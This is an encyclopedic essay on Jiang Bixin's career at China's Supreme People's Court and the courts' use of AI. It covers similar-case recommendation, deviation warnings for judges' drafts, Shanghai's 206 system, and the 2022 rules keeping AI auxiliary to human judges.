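# Jiang Bixin, China's smart courts and the limits of AI in judging

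## Jiang Bixin's career and the record of his views on AI

Jiang Bixin (江必新, born September 1956) is a Chinese jurist who specialises in constitutional and administrative law. He spent most of his career at the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, and was one of its vice-presidents when he left in April 2020. During his last years there, the SPC was moving the whole court system onto digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI), under a program it has called "smart courts" since 2016. Some of the software shows judges earlier judgments in similar cases, and some raises a warning when a draft judgment differs too much from those earlier results. In December 2022, after Jiang had left, the SPC issued national rules on how far judges may rely on such tools.

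### The Supreme People's Court and its vice-presidents

The SPC hears appeals and retrials, but much of its work resembles that of a ministry. It supervises the lower courts, sets their policy, plans their technology and issues interpretations of statutes that bind them. It also has a large caseload. In 2019 it accepted 38,498 cases, about 10% more than the year before, according to annual report figures discussed in *What Is the Impact of the SPC's Circuit Courts?* (2020) on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor.

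The court answers to the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. The court's president reports to the full NPC every spring, and the NPC's Standing Committee, which acts for the legislature between sessions, appoints and removes all the court's other judges, as Supreme People's Court Monitor explains in *Comings & Goings at the Supreme People's Court*. Those judges include the vice-presidents. Zhao (2019) wrote in *China's Supreme People's Court Appoints New Vice President* that there are usually five.

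A vice-president is a deputy to the president and oversees part of the court's work. Jiang oversaw administrative cases, the lawsuits that citizens and companies bring against government agencies. He also sat on the judicial committee, a body of senior judges that discusses difficult or important cases. The committee's decisions bind the judges who heard those cases.

The Communist Party has its own hierarchy alongside these judicial offices. A "leading Party members' group" heads the SPC, and the same people tend to fill the senior posts in both hierarchies. *Zhang Jun*, the Supreme People's Court's official biography of its current president, lists his post as Party group secretary before his presidency. Jiang was both vice-president of the court and deputy secretary of its Party group.

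### Judicial independence in Chinese law

Under Article 131 of China's Constitution, the people's courts exercise judicial power independently and according to law, free from interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals. This independence belongs to the courts as institutions, and the article does not mention individual judges. It also does not list the Communist Party among those barred from interfering.

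The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2015) set out how this arrangement was to work in its opinions on judicial responsibility, a reform document for all Chinese courts. The opinions put Party leadership first among the basic principles and the independent exercise of judicial power, under the Constitution and statutes, second. They also gave individual judges some protection. A judge may state an independent opinion on the facts and the law, and nobody may take action against a judge for doing the job except on grounds and by procedures fixed in law. The reform's slogan was that those who hear a case should decide it and answer for the decision.

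That slogan responded to an old complaint that senior officials who had never heard the evidence decided cases in Chinese courts. But in the same opinions, the SPC kept those officials' powers of "trial supervision" and "trial management", which let court presidents and division heads oversee how a judge handles cases, and described these powers as a safeguard for judging. It also made a judge's liability depend on personal fault as well as conduct. A Chinese judge therefore has recognised authority over certain decisions and must answer for them personally, but court leaders may oversee and manage the work.

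The SPC works under similar oversight from the Party. In the autumn of 2019 a central Party inspection group spent about two months examining the SPC's Party group, and it delivered its criticisms on 10 January 2020. Jiang was still deputy secretary at the time. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Central Inspection Group gives feedback to the Supreme People's Court (2020 edition)* (2020) treats the inspection as a sign that the SPC has a different role in its political system from the supreme courts of other major jurisdictions. The SPC also promised the Party leadership that January to serve the Party and state better, and it followed up in April with a series of policy documents. One of them, dated 1 April, was about modernising the judicial system, and Supreme People's Court Monitor read it as a signal of where the courts were heading in *Supreme People's Court's New Vision for the Chinese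 courts* (2020).

Whether AI threatens judicial independence in China therefore depends on whether independence belongs to the court or to the individual judge. Suppose a program flags an unusual draft judgment to the president of the court. No outsider has interfered, so the court remains independent as an institution, but the judge who wrote the draft may feel pressure to change it. A Chinese official can accurately defend the tool as consistent with independent adjudication, while a critic can object, just as accurately, that it narrows the judge's freedom to decide.

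### Smart courts

Zhou Qiang, then president of the SPC, promoted the smart court program (智慧法院) in November 2016 at the third World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said the courts would use big data, cloud computing, neural networks and machine learning, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Courts Look to AI for Smarter Judgments*.

The program covers more than the phrase "AI judge" suggests. Liu Yanhong, a criminal-law professor and dean at China University of Political Science and Law, divides it into four parts: litigation, trial, execution and management. Litigation covers services for the parties, such as online filing. Execution means enforcing judgments, for instance by finding a debtor's assets, and management means supervising the court's staff and caseload. Software works alongside the judge's decision-making only in the trial part. In *Practical Application and Prospects of AI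 Technology*, Liu credits the program's progress to planning under Zhou's leadership.

Xu Jianfeng, director of the SPC's information centre, told the *South China Morning Post* that by July 2022 the system had reached the desk of every working judge in the country. Stephen Chen, who wrote the article, also reported that the system could access police, prosecution and government databases, and that the SPC described AI as having a role in every verdict. Xu ran the office responsible for the technology and had reason to present it well. Judges can also ignore what appears on their screens, so a link to every desk does not mean influence on every decision. A Chinese law professor in the same article worried that technology companies and capital could erode judicial power. The private firms behind the software are outside the usual chain of court leaders and Party bodies.

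### Jiang's offices

Jiang comes from Zhijiang in Hubei province. He joined the Communist Party in 1975. He earned a bachelor's degree in law in 1982 and a master's in Chinese legal history in 1985, both at what is now Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and joined the SPC's research office in 1985. In 1988 he moved to the division for administrative cases, then a new field. China passed its Administrative Litigation Law, which gave citizens a general right to sue government agencies, only in 1989. Jiang became a judge of the division in 1993, its deputy head in 1995 and later its head. He also directed the office that handled state compensation, which the state owes to people its officials have wronged.

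He first became a vice-president of the SPC in December 2002. From 2004 to 2007 he was president of the Hunan High People's Court, the top court of a southern province, and in December 2007 he returned to the SPC as vice-president. At some point in this period he also finished a doctorate in constitutional and administrative law at Peking University. China Justice Observer's *Judge Jiang Bixin (江必新) of China's Supreme People's Court* gives his rank as Grand Justice of the second rank and lists a seat on the standing committee of the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corruption and disloyalty among Party members.

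Jiang's next career step, and the best documented, came on 25 December 2016, when the NPC Standing Committee appointed him head of the SPC's Third Circuit Court. It also appointed the heads of three other new circuit courts, the *Legal Daily* (法制日报, 2016) reported. China's circuit courts are branches of the SPC that hear cases in the regions so that people need not travel to Beijing. The first two had opened in early 2015 in Shenzhen, some 2,200 kilometres from the capital, and in Shenyang, about 700 kilometres away. They were also meant to receive petitioners, who bring grievances about cases to higher authorities in person. With the four new courts, the circuits covered six large regions.

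For his last three years or so at the SPC, Jiang ran one of its six circuits, which together heard almost 60% of the court's cases in 2019, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. The SPC had intended the circuits to take that load.

From 2018 to 2023 he was also a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which examines draft laws on all subjects before they go to a vote. In 2018 the Standing Committee gave it further duties, which in NPC Observer's translation include advancing constitutional review and carrying out constitutional interpretation. For about two years Jiang held senior posts in both the top court and the legislature to which that court answers. A strict separation of powers would rule this out, but China's system is not based on that principle.

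Jiang left the SPC's leadership in April 2020, and He Rong took over as deputy secretary of the Party group. China Daily reports that He Rong's previous posts, in Shaanxi province, ended the same month, and that He Rong later served as the SPC's vice-president in charge of daily affairs. The dates of Jiang's Hunan presidency and of his term on the legislative committee come from biographical summaries and are less certain than the date of the circuit court appointment.

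### What Jiang has said about technology and law

Two statements by Jiang touch on digital matters. He made the earlier one on 28 December 2016, when the Third Circuit Court opened in Nanjing and he explained to reporters how the SPC had chosen the court's judges. The twelve judges, including Jiang and two deputies, had an average age of 45 and averaged more than ten years on the bench. All had at least a master's degree, and six had doctorates in law. Jiang said that East China produces many new types of case in finance, the internet and environmental protection, and that the SPC had deliberately sent judges with a background in those fields. Ma, Shen and Wang (2016) reported the remarks for China News Service.

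This was about six weeks after Zhou's speech in Wuzhen, but Jiang was talking about a different subject, disputes that arise from the internet. He proposed handling them by picking people who understood the field. He did not discuss software that helps a judge decide.

The second statement is a 2024 academic article that Jiang, by then at Hunan University Law School, wrote with Wang Xin of the same school. It appeared in *Digital Rule of Law* (数字法治), a journal from the People's Court Press. The article is about how the legal thought of Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, should guide "Digital China", the government's plan to digitise the economy, the state and society.

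Jiang and Wang (2024), in *以习近平法治思想引领数字中国建设*, start from the premise that law should safeguard the Digital China plan. They take Xi's statements on the plan to cover the digital economy, government, society, "ecological civilisation" and culture. They then argue that the country needs a complete body of legal rules for Digital China, an efficient system for carrying them out, a strict system of supervision and a strong system of support. They believe that getting these right would speed up the building of a socialist rule-of-law state and a modern socialist country.

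It is hard to extract a personal position from this, because the four systems match, nearly word for word, four of the five that the Party's Central Committee set as goals for the whole legal system in October 2014. Jiang and Wang apply the formula to a new subject. They connect that subject to the courts at one point, where they call the guidance of Digital China by Xi's legal thought a foundation for modernising "political and legal work", the Party's term for the work of the courts, prosecutors, police and related agencies. But their abstract mentions neither AI nor judging. Strict supervision in this formula usually means oversight of how officials apply the law, and nothing in the abstract supports reading it as a demand that courts audit their algorithms.

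No statement by Jiang on AI in judging has come to light, including on whether judges must keep the final decision, whether AI may act only as an assistant, how open courts should be about their software, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how it affects independence and fairness. Speeches in *People's Court Daily*, the SPC's newspaper, or remarks at sessions of the legislature could still contain one.

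His office is weak evidence of his own views on AI. The SPC issues its policies in its own name, and Supreme People's Court Monitor has often remarked that the court puts the institution ahead of the individual judge. The published text of a policy would look the same whether a vice-president had drafted it, opposed it in private or had nothing to do with it. The people the sources connect with the smart court program are Zhou, who promoted it, and Xu, who ran the information centre. Jiang's known responsibilities were in administrative law and, from the end of 2016, in Nanjing.

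The SPC's best-known positions on the limits of AI also came after Jiang left the court. In the 2022 rules, which China Justice Observer has published in English, the SPC told courts to build a system of AI tools by 2025 to support judges and reduce their administrative work. On 9 March 2026, almost six years after Jiang's departure, Zhang Jun warned the NPC that reliance on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, as Caixin reported in *Two Sessions* (2026).

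## The tools built from 2013 to 2020 and their effect on judges' discretion

The SPC built its judging tools during Jiang's last seven years as a vice-president and started by collecting data. In its informatisation plan for 2013 to 2017, the court kept the planning of new information systems for itself, but local courts could develop their own software if it met national standards. This phase produced three public websites, which broadcast hearings, let parties follow their cases and published court decisions. The last of these, China Judgments Online, opened in 2013 and held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022. Papagianneas (2024) explains in *Smart courts, smart justice?* that such databases supply the past cases that recommendation and monitoring software needs.

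The SPC officially introduced the term "smart court" in its 2016 work report. Zhou Qiang asked courts to complete an intelligent information system by the end of 2017, to leave a digital trace of every step in trials and enforcement, and to use data analysis to make judgments more uniform. Oversight and consistency were thus aims from the start. In a 2017 opinion on speeding up the program, the SPC defined smart courts as courts that use advanced information systems to handle all business online, disclose the whole process as the law requires and offer "all-round intelligent services". It also asked for trial systems that were fully traceable and gave early warnings.

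By then, Jilin province's courts had moved their existing procedures online, while Zhejiang's had worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba on a separate process for disputes arising from Alibaba's shopping sites. In its 2017 opinion, the SPC ended the pilot phase and committed every court to the program, but the local systems still followed different technical standards and were hard to connect.

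In 2018, Jiang and Zheng Lihua published an article on the internet, big data, AI and "scientific legislation", the official term for well-founded lawmaking. Zuo Weimin's *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold", 2019) cites it among studies of AI's effects on particular fields of law. The 2018 article adds to the 2016 remarks and the 2024 article, but its title concerns how legislators make laws, so it is not evidence of Jiang's views on AI in judging.

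### The builders' case

The simplest argument for the tools was judges' workload. Li Lin and Tian He wrote in their 2017 report on court informatisation that lawsuits had multiplied while the number of judges had not risen to match. They added that a judge can know only a limited number of cases, which makes it hard to treat similar cases alike across a country as large as China.

Cui Yadong, then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, made a fuller case in October 2017 in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (Cui, 2017). He argued that software could search and sort statutes and precedents, leaving judges more time for reasoning. It could also give all judges the same reference points, which would reduce arbitrary differences between them. And if software checked evidence against fixed standards from the first day of an investigation,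 an early mistake would be less likely to go uncorrected until conviction.

Cui accepted that law is more than deduction from rules. He proposed that software settle simple questions by rule. For hard questions, it would form a provisional answer from the rules, the parties' statements and common sense, then test that answer against past cases. He was less careful in claiming that AI, having no desires or feelings, can keep human factors out, because the software learns from judgments that people wrote. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, warn that a system trained on biased decisions may entrench the bias.

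### How similar-case recommendation works

Faxin, a legal database that the SPC launched in 2016, is the main national example. Its later version runs inside judges' case-handling software. It extracts the legal relationship between the parties, the facts, the points in dispute and the legal basis from the digital case file. It then assembles these into a "portrait" of the case, and court staff correct the labels where necessary. Faxin also breaks earlier judgments into similar elements, so it can compare the new case with each judgment and score the similarity.

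A simple, invented score could divide the number of labels two cases share by the number of distinct labels between them. Suppose a theft case has five labels: entry into a home, a medium-sized loss, a confession, repayment and no earlier conviction. If an old judgment has four of the same labels and one different one, the cases share four of six distinct labels, so the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. A working system would need to give some labels more weight than others, since entry into a home matters more to the sentence than the brand of a stolen phone.

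The judge then sees the matches, which Faxin also sorts by authority. The SPC's guiding cases come first, followed by "typical" cases and then reference cases from the provincial high courts. Faxin ranks ordinary judgments by the level of the court. It also shows the legal provisions that seem to apply, with their purpose and revision history. The judge may ignore all of this, but the choice of labels and the ranking affect which precedents a busy judge reads.

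### How deviation warnings work

A deviation warning uses the same comparison to check the judge's draft. The software predicts an outcome from similar past cases and raises an alert if the draft departs from it by more than a set threshold. Li and Tian describe the alert as a reminder to double-check. They also describe alerts that appear when the parties' evidence differs from what parties filed in similar cases.

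In an invented example, the software predicts a sentence of 24 months and the judge drafts one of 36 months. The deviation is (36 − 24) / 24 = 50%. If the threshold is 30%, any draft above 31.2 months or below 16.8 months sets off an alert, including this one.

Now suppose the defendant is a repeat offender and the software missed this in the file. Under the sentencing guidelines, a judge may add 10% to 40% for a repeat offence, as Wu Yuhao (2021) notes in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"). With the full 40%, the prediction should have been 24 × 1.4 = 33.6 months. The draft is only about 7% higher than that, so the alert was a mistake. The opposite error is harder to notice, because a judge who overlooks the earlier conviction and drafts 24 months matches the prediction exactly and gets no warning.

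Chinese court data have serious gaps. Zuo points out that published judgments contain little of the information that decided the case. The panel's and judicial committee's discussions stay private, as do any political or social considerations behind the result. Corruption cases and lawsuits against the government, Jiang's own field, are also under-represented online. The SPC has scaled back the site since 2021, and Papagianneas cites research that found large-scale removal of criminal and administrative cases. Courts may have their own fuller databases, but private reasons for a decision are unlikely to appear there in a form that software can compare.

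### Shanghai's 206 system

Shanghai's 206 system applies these ideas to criminal cases and extends them to the police and prosecutors. It is named after 6 February 2017, when Party leaders visiting the Shanghai High People's Court gave the court the task of developing it. The court worked with the city's police and prosecutors and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

The developers first wrote standards for the evidence that each type of crime requires at each stage, from the opening of a case to trial. By October 2017 they had finished the standards for seven crimes, 1,039 in all. The software reads scanned documents, extracts the relevant facts and checks them against the standards and against one another. It alerts the official handling the case to any gap, procedural defect or contradiction. It can also recommend similar cases, suggest a sentence and draft documents.

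The evidence checks matter because the police collect the evidence, and Chinese courts are weaker than the police, so judges find it hard to challenge what they submit. Papagianneas suggests that the system could strengthen the courts' position. The system also made more work for police and prosecutors, some of whom resisted it. According to Cui's later account, a person still makes the final decision, and the SPC made this a national requirement in 2022. But the system can generate judgments in simple cases, and it records the meetings of judges' panels and even of the judicial committee.

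Cui, who was president of the court that built the system, reported results from a pilot that began in May 2017 at six courts, six prosecutors' offices and 13 police units. It covered homicide, theft, telecom fraud and the illegal taking of public deposits. By the end of October the system had handled 65 cases and 20,192 items of evidence, and had found 48 flaws. These figures do not show that it prevented a wrongful conviction, because Cui gave no comparison with cases handled without it and did not say how serious the flaws were.

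### How much the judge matters

Warnings about deviant sentences are useful only if sentences depend noticeably on which judge hears the case. Wu Yuhao tested whether they do, using 47,655 cases that 340 presiding judges decided in Beijing's lowest-level courts between 2014 and 2020. All the cases ended in a fixed prison term. The study covered only one city and one level of court, so the judges worked under the same local rules.

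He split the variation in sentences into differences between judges and differences among cases that the same judge heard. The judge's share is the between-judge variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For theft this is 18.08 / (18.08 + 214.20), or 7.8%. The last two columns of the table come from a later step, in which he flagged judges whose sentences were far from the average.

| Crime | Cases | Judges | Share of variation between judges | Judges flagged at 1 standard deviation | Judges flagged at 2 standard deviations |
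|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 23,300 | 275 | 7.8% | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6,300 | 231 | 6.1% | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 12,835 | 262 | 11.3% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 1,763 | 156 | 7.0% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Traffic offences | 3,457 | 216 | 5.3% | 23.2% | 6.9% |

Wu Yuhao thinks the share of variance due to judges is highest for intentional injury because those cases depend on provocation, family quarrels and other circumstances that judges weigh differently. He illustrates a 10% share with a three-year sentence that varies by about four months depending on the judge, but a share of variance is not a percentage of the sentence. The square root of the between-judge variance is a better guide. By that measure, judges typically differ from the average by about four months for theft and 11 months for fraud. Even these figures may be too high, because Wu Yuhao describes controls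 for the facts of each case only in the later step, and some judges may have heard more serious cases even though courts assign most cases at random.

For the later step he used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each recorded fact, such as the amount stolen or a confession, affects the sentence. He added a term for each judge that measures how many months longer or shorter that judge's sentences are than the average for comparable cases. The threshold for flagging a judge is a policy choice. A threshold of one standard deviation flags about a quarter of the judges, and a threshold of two flags 6% to 9%.

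Because this threshold depends on the spread among judges, some would exceed it even if they all sentenced almost alike. The problem is worse because the average judge in the sample heard only 11 robbery cases. Wu Yuhao is most concerned about judges who deviate across several crimes. He found 15 who exceeded the looser threshold for at least three of the five crimes, and seven who were unusually harsh for at least three. But when a quarter of judges exceed the threshold for each crime, some will exceed it for three crimes by chance.

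A larger study, *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*, covers 460,486 judgments from 2018 and 62 criminal charges. The researchers used a neural network to predict each sentence from the court's findings and reasoning. They scored each charge by dividing the median gap between the predicted and actual sentences by the median sentence. The highest scores were for dealing in obscene materials for profit, harbouring offenders and misappropriating funds.

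A high score may mean that judges disagree about a charge, or that the network predicts it badly. The network's input also included the judge's reasoning, so a judge's misreading of the facts could carry over into the prediction and hide the error. The researchers asked legal experts to examine two flagged cases, which is too few to estimate how often the method is wrong. Both studies support using such methods to choose cases for review, but neither shows that a flagged sentence is unjust.

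### Supervision by court leaders

The main objection to deviation warnings is that people other than the judge may see them. Fan Chuanming (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Panoptic View"), describes systems that raise an alert when a draft departs sharply from similar cases, so that court presidents and division heads can exercise their supervisory powers.

The 2015 reform took away court leaders' power to approve judgments in cases they had not heard. Leaders could still demand reports on four types of case: group disputes that might threaten social stability, difficult cases with a large social impact, cases in which the judge faced a complaint, and cases that might conflict with earlier decisions of the same court or a higher one. A deviation warning could help identify the last type. But many leaders hesitated to use these powers because they feared that others would treat supervision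 as illegal interference.

In *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, Papagianneas (2023) examines two platforms that courts built to solve this problem. The platform in Jiangxi province screens new cases, flags the four types and sends them to a court leader, who must choose a supervisory measure on the platform. The platform in the city of Yibin also records when a leader fails to respond. Leaders there who disagree with a ruling may not change it themselves and must refer the case to a meeting of judges or to the judicial committee. If a judge misses a deadline, the Yibin platform can freeze the case until a leader has reviewed it.

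Papagianneas concludes that such platforms make political supervision a regular part of court procedure. They also make improper pressure riskier, because they log what leaders do. His evidence is largely official reports, and he says it cannot show how judges or leaders behave in practice. According to the Jiangxi report itself, some local courts made little use of the platform, and lower-court judges were reluctant to object when a higher court changed their rulings.

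Fan is more pessimistic. He compares the judge's position to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Court leaders once saw mainly finished documents but can now follow a case as it develops, and the judge cannot watch them in return. Digital records also feed into performance reviews, which affect bonuses and promotion. Fan argues that a judge who wants to do well will therefore use less discretion and stay close to the standard result. Similar cases would get similar outcomes, but the judge would not have asked whether the law's purpose calls for a different one.

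This argument is theoretical, and Fan does not measure whether judges have changed their sentences. The logs in Jiangxi and Yibin are a partial answer to it, because they also expose leaders to scrutiny. But higher courts can use those logs to evaluate leaders, which gives the lowest-ranking judge little protection against a lawful request to reconsider a draft.

Wu Yuhao replies that unchecked discretion is also unfair. A defendant should not serve extra months because of which judge received the file, and people who see this happen have less reason to respect the law. He would leave most judges alone and look closely at the few outliers. His safeguards address some of Fan's concerns. He wants supervisors to publish the method, tell judges about the monitoring, let them object, and interview a flagged judge before drawing conclusions. The interview is especially important because a superior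 or the judicial committee may have influenced the sentence. The safeguards are weaker against a mistake that most judges share, because if most judges are too harsh, the software will flag the lenient judge who is right.

### Use in practice

The tools' effect depends on whether judges use them, and in 2019 Zuo found that many did not. Judges in one city told him that their similar-case system failed to find close matches, covered only a few provinces and had gaps of several years. Many of them used commercial search sites instead. Some judges in Jiangsu said they had never used their province's much-publicised system. Zuo gives no counts, so his interviews cannot show how common this was, but they are better evidence of daily practice than the courts' publicity.

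The tools have spread since then. In 2020 the SPC issued two opinions on searching for similar cases and applying the law consistently, and it responded to them with the later version of Faxin. By the end of 2021, according to official figures that Fan cites, 3,256 courts had software that could recommend similar cases automatically. No comparable national figure shows how often judges open or follow the recommendations. The SPC added an AI platform for judges in December 2024, though Backer (2025) notes in *Smart Court, Smarter Party* that the court appears to have dropped the name "smart courts".

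The best recent figures come from Shanghai's prosecutors, who use the 206 system to recommend sentences to judges. Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. The software may have improved the recommendations, but prosecutors may also have used it more in simple cases, where agreement is easier. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the suggested sentence first struggled greatly to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different one. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it.

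## The limits set on AI since 2022 and how they work in practice

The SPC set its national limits on AI more than two and a half years after Jiang left the court. It issued the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Application of AI in the Judicial Field* on 8 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five of the 20 articles contain principles for using AI, and most of the others promote its use. Courts were to have a basic system of AI tools in place by 2025. By 2030, the system should support every stage of court work, and the public should generally accept the rules for using AI. The research agenda in the *Opinions* already included large language models for legal work.

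### The five principles

The principle of security and legality bars courts from using AI products that break the law and requires them to protect state secrets and personal information. The fairness principle requires AI products to be free of discrimination and bias. Flawed data or models must not affect the course or outcome of a trial, and disadvantaged people must get the help they need. The principle of public order and good morals requires AI to conform to the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of public virtues. Under this principle, courts should also manage ethical risks and find out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

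The auxiliary principle is the most important limit. However advanced the technology becomes, AI may not decide a case in a judge's place, and its output may serve only as a reference. The judges who decide a case are responsible for the result. All users may choose whether to accept AI's help and may stop using it at any time.

This leaves courts a lot of room to use software. The SPC's list of tasks that AI may support includes reviewing evidence, "adjudication assistance" in every type of case, and drafting legal documents. A program may therefore draft a judgment as long as a judge makes the decision. The SPC also accepts AI output as a reference for trial supervision and management, and it lists deviation warnings under court management, separately from the tools that help judges with cases. The auxiliary principle therefore prevents software from replacing a judge, but it doesn't protect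 the judge from pressure by a court president who has seen a deviation warning.

The transparency principle covers how a system collects data, interprets legal language and reasons towards a suggestion. All of this must be explainable, testable and verifiable, so that "relevant responsible entities" can review, assess and register it. When a court starts using a product, users must also get a clear explanation of its functions, performance and limits. But the SPC does not name the responsible entities or require courts to give the parties in a case this explanation. A court could arguably comply by having its own information office review a technical file.

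### What the Opinions leave out

The SPC set no penalty for a judge who lets software decide, or for a court leader who presses a judge to follow it. In *China*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) classes the Opinions as policy guidance rather than enforceable regulation, but adds that the general sanctions in the Judges Law could apply to misuse of AI. Disciplinary committees examine, for example, whether a judge deliberately broke the law or reached a wrong judgment through gross negligence. They are unlikely to notice a judge who copies a recommendation without thinking if the result is right, although this also breaches the auxiliary principle.

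The Opinions also give litigants no right to learn that a judge used AI and no procedure for challenging the AI's output. The right to decline AI belongs to "users", a term that covers a person who asks a court's online assistant a question but probably not a defendant whose file the judge runs through sentencing software. The defendant can still appeal against the judgment, but cannot contest the software's recommendation without knowing about it.

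At least one Chinese court has required litigants to be much more open about AI use. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court suspected that a lawyer had used AI to prepare a submission about an arbitration agreement. According to the Oxford Institute, it ordered the lawyer to disclose the tools, the purpose and the exact passages involved, and to confirm that a qualified person had checked them. That September the court issued trial guidelines under which litigants must reportedly disclose even their prompts when AI use could affect the outcome. The court justified disclosure on the grounds of the fairness, transparency and integrity of the proceedings, which also apply when a judge uses AI.

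### Why Chinese scholars want judges to decide

Ma Changshan, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, made a detailed case for these limits in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The Reshaping Effects of Judicial AI and Their Limits", 2020), two years before the SPC issued them. He is enthusiastic about much of the technology and thinks a model trained on hundreds of thousands of judgments could combine the experience of many judges and even out their individual errors. He also thinks algorithms can promote formal justice, which means applying the same rules in the same way to similar cases. But he concludes that in difficult cases it will be hard to use them to achieve substantive justice, which means reaching the right result after considering everything at stake.

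One of Ma's examples is Liao Dan, whose wife had kidney failure. Liao forged a hospital's payment stamp and over four years obtained treatment worth more than 170,000 yuan without paying. In 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud and gave him a suspended three-year sentence. Software can easily compare the amount with other frauds, but weighing his motive against the hospital's loss is harder. Ma argues that people have no agreed ranking of such values, so a judge has to balance them in each case.

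He adds that no collection of past judgments can cover every situation and that statistical similarity cannot replace reasoning about causes. He also thinks litigants need human compassion. Like Zuo, he points out that political influences on a judgment, such as officials' instructions and public anger, often go unrecorded, so software cannot learn from them. This may explain why a program fails to predict what a court will do, but it is a poor reason for leaving the decision to judges, because a program that ignored an official's private instruction might come closer to the law than a ruling changed by it.

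Zheng Xi, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argues in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* ("Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI and Its Regulation", 2025) that defendants cannot properly question software when its data and algorithm are secret. Zheng warns that if software and its makers influence a ruling, everyone involved can blame someone else for a mistake. Chinese lawyers also appeal to a principle that judges should examine the evidence personally instead of relying on someone else's account of it.

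### Which reasons survive better AI

Some of these arguments have already weakened. Ma was writing about programs that reduced law to yes-or-no code and calculated probabilities. Today's AI agents, programs that carry out a task with little supervision, can plan, reason in steps and use other software. A language model can set out the arguments for leniency and severity in Liao's case in ordinary prose. As late as 2025, Zheng wrote that AI still had a low level of intelligence and so should not assess evidence or establish facts. If that were the only reason for the limit, it would have to be lifted as AI improves.

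The principle that judges should examine evidence personally rests partly on their skill too. If software became better than judges at spotting false testimony, that would be a reason to use the software. But a defendant may still have a claim to be heard by the person who decides the case. Zheng's worry about secrecy is a separate problem, which disclosure would do more to solve than a more capable model would.

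The argument from responsibility does not depend on how good the software is. A court can discipline or dismiss a judge, but those penalties mean nothing for a program. Legislatures also appoint judges and can remove them, and nobody has given a model comparable authority to choose between leniency and deterrence. Better reasoning would not make the model's choices legitimate.

Ma's point about appeals should also hold as models improve. China has four levels of courts, and if all of them used the same model, a higher court would tend to repeat the lower court's mistakes. If each level used a different model, equal quality would be hard to guarantee. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but an appeal to the same model would still do little to catch the rest.

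The reasons based on legitimacy also have a weakness, because they justify giving the decision to a judge only if the judge really makes it. If the judge signs whatever the program produces, there is someone to blame, but the defendant has not received a human decision.

### How court leaders restated the limits

Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, gave three principles for "digital courts" in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts", 2024). Judges must keep their primary role, courts must protect judicial data, and models must be reliable, which includes being explainable and testable. Jia expects advanced systems to establish facts, find the relevant law and apply it. He would still treat their output as a "reference answer", so his version of the auxiliary principle applies even to highly capable AI.

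Leaders of the Supreme People's Court (SPC) repeated this position in 2025. On 23 April Deng Xiuming, a vice-president of the court, told chief justices from the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a group of mostly Asian states, that human judges remain solely responsible for legal decisions (SPC, *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary*, 2025). In September SPC judge Liu Guixiang also insisted that humans make the decisions, and named bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks as risks (Yoo, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, 2025).

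Zhang Jun, the SPC's president, devoted one sentence to AI in his work report to the NPC in March 2026. He said courts should develop AI trial systems steadily and prudently, keep them "auxiliary" and accept that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The draft text of the speech does not contain the warning about algorithms and fairness that Caixin reported, and the "red line" in Caixin's headline is stronger than Zhang's wording.

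Just before that sentence, Zhang praised a single national platform that lets courts supervise every case from start to finish. He also reported that court leaders had reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025. Zhu (2026) describes this review as a notable concern of Zhang's in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*. Zhang thus called in the same speech for judges to bear sole responsibility and for their superiors to see more of their work. None of these statements added a penalty for breaking the auxiliary principle or gave litigants a new right.

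### Whether judges are free to disagree

The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2022 that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing any rejection of its advice. No SPC rule imposing this duty has come to light, so it is unclear whether the duty ever applied nationally or still exists anywhere. Chen reported that the SPC's information centre was at the time describing software that recommended laws, drafted documents and altered what it identified as human errors in a verdict.

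A duty to consult AI would conflict with the auxiliary principle, which lets users decline AI's help. A duty to explain why AI's advice was rejected is easier to defend, because the judge still decides and the explanation could expose careless reasoning. But if judges had to give extra reasons only when they disagreed with the AI, agreeing would become easier. A more balanced rule would require reasons in both cases. In the Opinions, the SPC did not expressly repeal any earlier duty or say whether a court may require an explanation.

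Shanghai's courts have had something similar in practice. Ma, citing an official of the SPC's judicial reform office, reports that if a judge leaves a draft unchanged after a deviation warning from the 206 system, the software sends the draft to the head of the division for discussion. The judge need not accept the software's answer, but the division head will know about the disagreement.

Jia describes a larger network of alerts. By June 2024 the city's courts had built 1,390 models and put more than 320 of them into their case-handling software. A judge who receives an alert must respond within a set time, and developers use the responses to check whether the model is helpful. In Jia's account, ignoring an alert is not an offence in itself, but if a judge ignores alerts, seriously breaks the law or procedure, and causes a major error, the court may investigate the judge as well as correct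 the case.

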